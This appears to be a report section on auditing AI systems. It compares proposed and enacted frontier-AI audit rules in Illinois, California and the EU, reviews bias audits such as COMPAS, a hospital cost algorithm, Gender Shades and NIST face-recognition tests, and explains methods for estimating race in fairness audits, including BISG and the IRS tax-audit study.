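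Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, ranging from just below power grids to above nuclear cybersecurity. On this evidence, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access or involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle most governance and security reviews, as well as standard black-box tests. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public auditing staff. For comparison, the independent experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the European AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

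The scores are based on rough proxies, such as the length of technical standards as a measure of uncertainty and the number of news results as a measure of public attention. More importantly, Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the audit regimes worked. They assume a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, so the pattern supports their recommendation only if existing arrangements are broadly sensible.

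They also discuss information mainly as something an auditor must get from the audited company. But they say public bodies have two advantages in getting access, security clearances and legal mandates, and these also matter for information held elsewhere. A private auditor cannot give itself a clearance or a mandate, though it can hire experts and sign contracts.

### Private auditors and who should pay them

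Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Stein and colleagues also give private firms a large role, and Robert Trager co-authored both papers. The papers differ most over the sensitive tests that Stein and colleagues want public bodies to join directly.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

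- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides. It matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Level 3 takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines more of its systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
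- Level 4 would be continuous and could rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels mainly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company. An audit could reach level 4 and still lack information the company never had. This matters for social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm, which are one of the four categories of risk Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. Some of the evidence about those effects is in medical records and the experience of users' families.

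To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. MINT reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Refusing cash removes the most obvious financial pressure, but AVERI still depends on these companies for model access it would otherwise have to buy.

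Philanthropy probably could not pay for audits of a whole industry. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The second idea resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which polluters no longer chose their auditors. Such a rule would give auditors less reason to please the company, though someone would still have to choose the auditors and decide how much evidence they should collect.

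### What current laws require

The three main sets of rules for frontier developers are two American state laws and a European code of practice. None of them requires a hospital, court, researcher or other outside party to give an auditor information it holds.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act |
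| Outside examination | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | None required | External evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Role of outside holders | May report incidents | May report incidents | May report incidents; developers must tell them how |

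Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's requirement for an annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

AVERI endorsed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), even though the Act lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

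Under the Act, the auditor must receive access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. The clause does not name who must grant this access, but the rest of the Act makes it implausible that outside holders of information must. The fines for failing to have an audit apply only to large developers, and the developer imposes the security rules that accompany the access, such as limits on taking notes.

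What the audit covers also limits what the auditor needs to know. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the related duties. If the framework includes a weak test for help with biological weapons, the auditor can find that the developer ran the test as promised without knowing enough to see that it was weak.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires no audit. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. In both states, members of the public can report a critical safety incident. State officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A hospital could report what it knows this way, but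 neither law gives an auditor a right to ask the hospital for more.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further by committing developers that sign it to gather evidence not tied to their own models, through methods such as expert interviews, surveys and community consultations. After release, they must monitor their models' effects, for example by talking to the people affected or supporting independent research. Independent evaluators must also test the most advanced models before release, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

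Several provisions allow for gaps in what developers know. A developer must describe how other companies have built its model into their systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". An incident report must note any missing facts. The list of possible test methods includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests that stand in for knowledge the developer may not have.

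The code protects outsiders who are willing to share information, such as a researcher with a reserved test, more than the Illinois law does. The Illinois law's security rules protect the developer's material. Under the code, a developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test, or train its models on them, without the evaluator's express permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and disclosure, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

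The code also refers to Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such a provider may be a separate company that built its product on a developer's model, so it may know things the developer does not. But it has to report only after something has gone wrong, and the report goes to the authority. An auditor who wanted to compare a hiring tool's ordinary decisions with what later happened to applicants would still need someone to volunteer the records. EU rules on data intermediaries govern how organisations may broker that kind of sharing. In the United States, federal agencies test some models using their own knowledge, under arrangements separate from these state laws.

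## Bias audits that relied on outcomes and test data held by others

Between 2016 and 2019, four audits found that widely used software worked differently for people of different races or sexes. No AI law entitled the auditors to information that the developers did not hold, so journalists used an open-records law, health researchers worked with a hospital, computer scientists labelled their own photographs, and a government agency used the government's photographs.

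| System | What the developer had | What the audit also needed | Who supplied it, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending | The formula and its own accuracy study | Scores, race and later arrests in a place that used the score | A Florida sheriff's office, court clerk and prisons department, under open-records law |
| A health-care risk algorithm | The algorithm and national insurance data | Patients' illnesses and race, compared with their scores | A hospital that used the algorithm, for ethically reviewed research |
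| Services that guess a person's sex from a photograph | The software and its training data | Enough darker-skinned faces, labelled by sex and skin type | Researchers, using photographs from parliaments' websites |
| Face-recognition programs from 99 developers | The software | Millions of photographs of people whose identity and background were on record | American government agencies, which let the tester use the photographs but not the developers |

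### Court records and the COMPAS score

Judges in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which ran from 1 to 10, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019), calculated the scores from 137 questions. Defendants answered some of these, and the other answers came from criminal records. None of the questions was about race. Northpointe told the news organisation ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the exact calculations secret.

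ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists compared COMPAS scores with criminal records, without needing the calculations behind the scores. They asked the sheriff's office for the scores and received them for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 had been scored before trial. The sheriff's office had also recorded each defendant's race. The journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

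Following Northpointe's guide, ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. It treated medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
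| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Northpointe replied that the third row was the right comparison. A judge sees the label and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and on that measure the label meant roughly the same for both groups.

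Northpointe had also compared the races in its own 2009 study. It measured how often the score ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not, and found 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but also nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.3%. A developer could check its score by race this way and still miss the difference in errors that ProPublica found.

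### Why the two measures of fairness conflict

Both sides calculated their figures correctly. The measures conflict because the two groups had different rearrest rates in ProPublica's data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 72% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

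- In group A, it flags 600 people, of whom 360 reoffend. The other 240 are false alarms, which is 48% of the 500 people who do not reoffend.
- In group B, it flags 480 people, of whom 288 reoffend. The other 192 are false alarms, which is 32% of the 600 people who do not reoffend.

The flag is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not reoffend are 50% more likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

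Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
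- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

yp + x(1 − p) = p

This rearranges to x(1 − p) = (1 − y)p, or p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, in which case x is 0, y is 1 and the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The result applies to both software and human judges who estimate risks.

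*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool can partly avoid this conflict by producing calibrated scores and, separately, recommendations with equal error rates. When tested on COMPAS, this method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. But a recommendation then implies a different chance of reoffending in each group. Suppose the tool in the example above flagged 70% of reoffenders and 40% of everyone else in both groups. About 64% of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, but only 54% in group B.

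Auditors can use court records to check which fairness conditions a score meets, but not to decide which condition a court should care about most. The records also show arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and an audit based on arrests will count their higher risk scores as correct. The Broward records covered only local charges, so they also missed people who reoffended elsewhere.

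Because the records were public, ProPublica could publish its data for others to check. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the journalists had kept some reoffenders they should have dropped because their follow-up was too short. This error made reoffending look more common than it was and changed the figures in the third row of the table, but it did not change the error rates in the first two rows, on which ProPublica based its charge.

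### Hospital records and predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

A large academic hospital that used the algorithm supplied records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. As a customer, the hospital had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the researchers also knew what the developer had built the algorithm to predict. The hospital also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which showed how ill its patients were more fully than insurance claims do.

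The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. They could not publish the patients' records, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that imitated the real one. This protected the patients, but outsiders could not check the original data the way they had checked ProPublica's.

The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3% for the programme. Black patients at that threshold were sicker than white patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

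The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, was biased because it predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for need. Costs usually rise with illness, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care and less trust in it. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

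The algorithm looked fair when judged on how well it predicted cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one. An auditor who accepted the developer's definition of success would therefore have found little wrong, however much access the developer gave.

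Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk patients was:

- 14.1% when the algorithm predicted total costs;
- 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays;
- 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. They reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enrol them in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

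The researchers then told the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the developer and researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The developer must therefore have been able to identify or estimate its patients' race and measure their illnesses, so it could have found the bias without the hospital. This makes the case a weaker example of information that only an outsider holds. The researchers' main contribution was to compare the score with illness instead of cost, and an auditor with full access to the developer's national data could have done the same. The hospital's records mattered because they let the researchers look for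 bias without the developer's permission.

Finding such a bias may not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reexamined the problem using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and still identified which outcome would produce the least bias. But the method could only compare outcomes that someone had already recorded.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* showed that giving a model an extra input about each person can improve its predictions of a stand-in for the real outcome while making its predictions of the real outcome less accurate. For example, a defendant's neighbourhood may help to predict arrest because police patrol it heavily, even if it does little to predict who commits crimes.

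The improved results came from an experiment, and the developer planned to include the changes in a later version. Outsiders cannot easily follow what happened next because the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. Eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the results.

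### A labelled test set for face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. None had published the software's accuracy on the standard tests. Those tests would have hidden any weakness on darker-skinned faces, because most of the faces in them were light-skinned. In one, a US government collection called IJB-A, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women.

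Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for having many women in parliament and a wide range of skin types. Three people labelled each photograph, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type on a six-point medical scale. They counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

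The photographs were already public, so the developers could have made a similar test themselves at modest cost. The table shows the percentage of faces that each company's software got wrong.

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
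| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that picture quality could not fully explain the gap. The European parliaments tended to have sharper photographs, so the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software made no errors there on men or lighter women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker women. The researchers could not identify the cause because they had not seen the companies' training data.

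They sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, without company names in it, and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving it. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again. They had not yet given the photographs to any company, so the test also worked as a reserved test. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen:

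- from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft;
- from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++;
- from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These error rates suggest that being named publicly pushed the first three companies to improve. But nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unclear how much they had changed since then.

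*Saving Face* (2020) provides further evidence from a different set of photographs. By then, Amazon had also been through a public audit and updated its software. Amazon's gap on this task was 0.5 percentage points and Microsoft's was 0.25, compared with 19.1 for another company, Clarifai. The companies that had improved still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may lead companies to reduce gaps only on the task the auditors tested.

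### Government photographs and submitted software

An auditor testing face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, needs several photographs of each person. To measure rare errors, it also needs photographs of a very large number of people. The American government has such collections because it photographs travellers, visa applicants and people under arrest.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, tests face-recognition software on photographs that the developers never receive and so cannot use for training. Developers send NIST finished programs without the source code, and NIST runs them on its own computers, which it can do without knowing how the software works.

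Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published the agency's main study of differences between groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, in December 2019. They tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Police had recorded race for the mugshots, but for the other collections the researchers mostly had to use country of birth instead.

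They measured two kinds of error. In a false positive, the program matches photographs of two different people, which could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead police to the wrong suspect. In a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With the mugshots, false positives were most common for American Indians, and more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. With the visa and immigration photographs, false-positive rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women generally had more false positives than men.

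The gap varied widely by developer. Several programs from China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate programs for searching large databases had gaps too small for NIST to detect. The results from China suggest that more varied training data might reduce the gap. NIST could not test this because developers had sent it their programs but not their training data.

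In 2022 NIST published a further report on how to summarise differences between groups. In 2023 it split the programme into one part for face recognition and another for face analysis, such as estimating a person's age. It was still testing new submissions in 2025.

Repeated testing by a public body lets buyers compare products over time, which a single academic study cannot do. But developers choose whether to take part and which version to submit. Amazon, whose error rates Raji and Buolamwini had criticised, did not submit its software for NIST's 2019 study. It sold face recognition as an online service and said the test did not suit that kind of software.

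### How far the method carries over to general-purpose AI

Each of these systems made one defined judgement, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again or whether two photographs showed the same person, and somebody could later mark it right or wrong. A general-purpose model may write a cover letter, explain a diagnosis and fix a computer program within an hour, and there may be no agreed right answer for any of these tasks.

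The method carries over best when a deployer uses a general-purpose model for one fixed decision. If a bank has a model sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", an auditor could compare the decisions with the bank's records of later repayments, much as ProPublica compared scores with arrests.

Even then, some outcomes would be missing, because nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid a loan the bank refused. The Broward data had a similar problem, because defendants in jail had less opportunity to reoffend. The findings might also stop applying if the bank changed the model's instructions or the developer replaced the model.

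Open-ended use requires different methods, and one possibility comes from older studies of discrimination. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an American experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of people with the same background story asked about flats to rent. Landlords told 80% of the white pairs that a flat was available, but fewer than half of the minority pairs. An auditor can send a chatbot the same request under different names and compare the replies, without needing a record of what happened afterwards.

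Choosing what to test is also harder. Buolamwini and Gebru needed 1,270 faces to test one task. Testing 100 tasks at the same scale would require 127,000 examples, each with an agreed right answer, and would still cover a small part of what people do with a chatbot. If developers mainly fix what auditors test, as *Saving Face* suggests, good results on those tasks may reveal little about the rest. Auditors can ask many people to look for problems, as the title of *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) suggests, but volunteers may overlook harms they have never experienced.

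Auditors may also need more access to a general-purpose model than they did in these four audits, none of which required the developer's source code. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, accepts that a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination. But it reports that respondents to its consultation thought auditors might need much more to assess how someone could misuse a large language model.

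NIST's method of keeping the test data and running developers' software on it would in principle suit general-purpose models, because the test data stays private. But developers would have to hand over their models. Many of today's leading developers guard their model weights closely and offer their models only as online services, as Amazon did with face recognition.

Successful audits of this kind are also unusual, even for systems that make a single decision. Urman and colleagues found that independent researchers mostly audit online platforms, where they can often collect data themselves. Audits are rarer in hiring, policing and banking, and Urman and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of access to data. Broward County had strong open-records laws, and the hospital was willing to work with researchers. A private employer would not have the same legal duty and would have little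 reason to volunteer its data.

All four auditors also had some way to sort people into groups, which banks and chatbot companies often lack.

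## Bias audits when nobody has recorded race or other group membership

To check whether its credit-card model treats Black and white applicants differently, a bank has to know which applicants are Black. American law generally forbids the bank from asking. Other organisations are allowed to ask but choose not to. A model can be biased even if it doesn't use race, as the hospital algorithm was, so an auditor still has to estimate people's race or find someone else who has recorded it.

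### Mortgages and other consumer credit

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex and to report the answers. The government publishes the records without names, so anyone can compare approval rates by race.

For most other consumer credit, by contrast, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars a lender from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless another rule requires it. FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), the manual that federal bank examiners use, lists an exception for a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance. Applicants may decline to answer, and the lender must not use their answers in its decision. A lender can therefore collect this information to check for disparities in its own lending, but an outside auditor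 cannot require it to do so.

The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, because a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race cannot easily act on it. It also hides discrimination from anyone who looks for it later. Small-business lending is moving towards the mortgage model. From January 2028, a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised in 2026 will require lenders to collect data on applications, including whether women or members of minorities own the business.

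### American credit law in 2026

A bias audit matters most in law where a lender can be liable for "disparate impact", meaning a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages one group without a sufficient business reason. A plaintiff can sometimes prove intentional discrimination with a single email, but proving disparate impact requires a comparison between groups.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The agency holds that the Act never provided for disparate impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement by the spring and was looking instead for direct evidence of intent.

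The National Urban League, a civil rights group, sued over the rule in federal court on 29 October, together with an association of Massachusetts community developers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit to challenge the rule.

Other laws still give lenders a reason to measure disparities. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike that rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

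The CFPB's changes did not lift the ban on asking about race. A card issuer in a state without its own rule therefore faces the same obstacle to a bias audit as before, but has less legal reason to overcome it.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The CFPB's own answer to the missing data was a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Census tables show how people with each surname divide among racial groups, and how each group is spread across the country. The method combines the two:

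P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) P(g|r′), summing over every group r′

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g a small area. P(r|s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g|r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area.

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. The applicant's area contains 0.0002 of all the country's A members and 0.00005 of its B members. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is:

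(0.5 × 0.0002) / (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = 0.0001 / 0.000125 = 80%

This does not mean that 80% of the area's residents belong to A. If the country has 20 million A members and 200 million B members, then 4,000 A members and 10,000 B members live in the area, so B members are the majority there. The applicant still probably belongs to A, because the surname is ten times as common among A members as among B members.

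The formula assumes that surname and area are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails if, for example, B members with a surname typical of A tend to live near A members, perhaps because they married into A families. Surname and address then carry some of the same information, which the formula counts twice.

The method also needs a table that links names or places to the attribute. The United States has one for race, but no comparable table exists for disability or sexual orientation. Surnames also reveal little about either.

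### How the estimates mislead

Estimates of borrowers' race supported a $98 million case against a large car-loan company, and critics objected that the estimation method exaggerated disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens.

Auditors can use each person's probability of belonging to each group to estimate a gap between groups, either by thresholding or by weighting. With thresholding, the auditor assigns people to a group if their probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, and drops anyone who doesn't exceed it for any group. With weighting, a person with an 80% chance of belonging to group A and a 20% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B.

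Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. Thresholding at 50% labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under three lending policies. Chen and colleagues devised the first two, and the third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped.

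| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve B applicants 10 points more often than their A neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve B applicants 10 points less often than their A neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Under the first policy, thresholding counts 30 successful B applicants as A and 30 rejected A applicants as B. Both mistakes widen the gap. Weighting gives the right answer here because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. When they do not, its error is:

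weighted gap − true gap = −E[Cov(Y, A | Z)] / Var(A)

Y is 1 for an approval, A is 1 for a member of the advantaged group, and Z is the information used to guess group membership, here the neighbourhood. Under the third policy the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood and the variance is 0.25, so weighting understates the gap by 0.021 / 0.25, or 8.4 points. An auditor who uses weighting is therefore most likely to miss part of the gap where a lender treats neighbours of different races differently, the kind of discrimination most people would find hardest to excuse.

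Chen and colleagues then tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' race. They guessed race from the census tract alone, because the public data omit surnames. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made thresholding worse and increased the share of applicants it dropped from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off did better only because its errors happened to offset each other.

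When a decision is automated, the auditor can predict race from every input the model uses. People with the same inputs then get the same decision, so the decision cannot covary with race among them, and weighting by race probabilities avoids the bias that such covariance would cause. But this requires accurate race probabilities for every combination of inputs, which census tables do not supply.

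### Tax audits by race

Proxy inference has been used to study a government algorithm at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the IRS audits the returns of Black taxpayers more often than others. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury as well as academics from Stanford and other universities.

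They used about 148 million individual returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary tax audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. At least one of the three was missing for 27% of the returns, and for those they used what remained.

Instead of choosing one estimate of the gap, they looked for two that would lie on either side of it. One was the weighted estimate. For the other, they fitted a straight line to tax-audit rates against the probability of being Black, and read off the difference between a probability of zero and a probability of one. If D is the true gap, this linear estimate is:

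D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Two estimates of the racial gap in IRS audit rates use each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black. One is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher probability, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. The other, a weighted estimate, is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same probability. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

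Checking the conditions required a group of taxpayers whose race was on record. North Carolina's public voter register includes race, and Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to it by name and address. They did this in an isolated computing environment and gave the academics only anonymised results. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

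The weighted estimate of the gap was 0.81 percentage points, with 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others facing tax audits. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers faced tax audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

These bounds depend on the voter records. The method of Kallus and colleagues, which allows for every pattern that fits the two datasets, could not even show which group faced more tax audits. Elzayn and colleagues got a useful answer by adding assumptions and then finding outside data to test them. Registered voters whose records match a tax return may differ from other taxpayers. Among people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the researchers also could not confirm that the linear estimate was an upper bound.

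Among people who did claim the credit, the gap was between 1.96 and 2.90 points. Black claimants faced more tax audits than other claimants who had underreported tax by similar amounts, so larger errors did not explain the gap. The researchers used nearly 72,000 tax audits of randomly chosen returns to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. An algorithm that looked for wrongly claimed credits chose Black claimants more often than others, while one that looked for the largest total underpayment chose them less often, because the largest underpayments tended to involve unreported business income among non-Black claimants. As with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, much of the disparity came from the choice of what to predict. Selecting by total underpayment would also find more unpaid tax, but each tax audit would cost more.

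According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*, the findings led Democratic lawmakers and others to press the IRS for a remedy. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than expected.

### Leaving the attribute with a third party

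Auditors don't need to estimate people's race if people will tell someone what it is. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed giving this information to a trusted third party, which could report disparities in the company's decisions or help the company train a fairer model. Customers might trust the third party more than the company, but it would hold a sensitive database, and someone would have to pay for it and be responsible for any leaks.

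Niki Kilbertus and colleagues removed the need for that database in *Blind Justice* (2018). Each user sends ordinary data to the company but splits the group attribute into two encrypted parts, one for the company and one for a regulator. Neither part reveals anything alone. The company and regulator then check whether a model meets a chosen fairness condition using multi-party computation, which lets them calculate jointly on data that neither can read. They can also train a model to meet the condition, and later confirm that a particular decision came from the model they checked. The scheme protects users only if the company and regulator do not combine their parts. The researchers tested it on standard research datasets, so they did not have to persuade real customers to state their group membership, or to do so truthfully.

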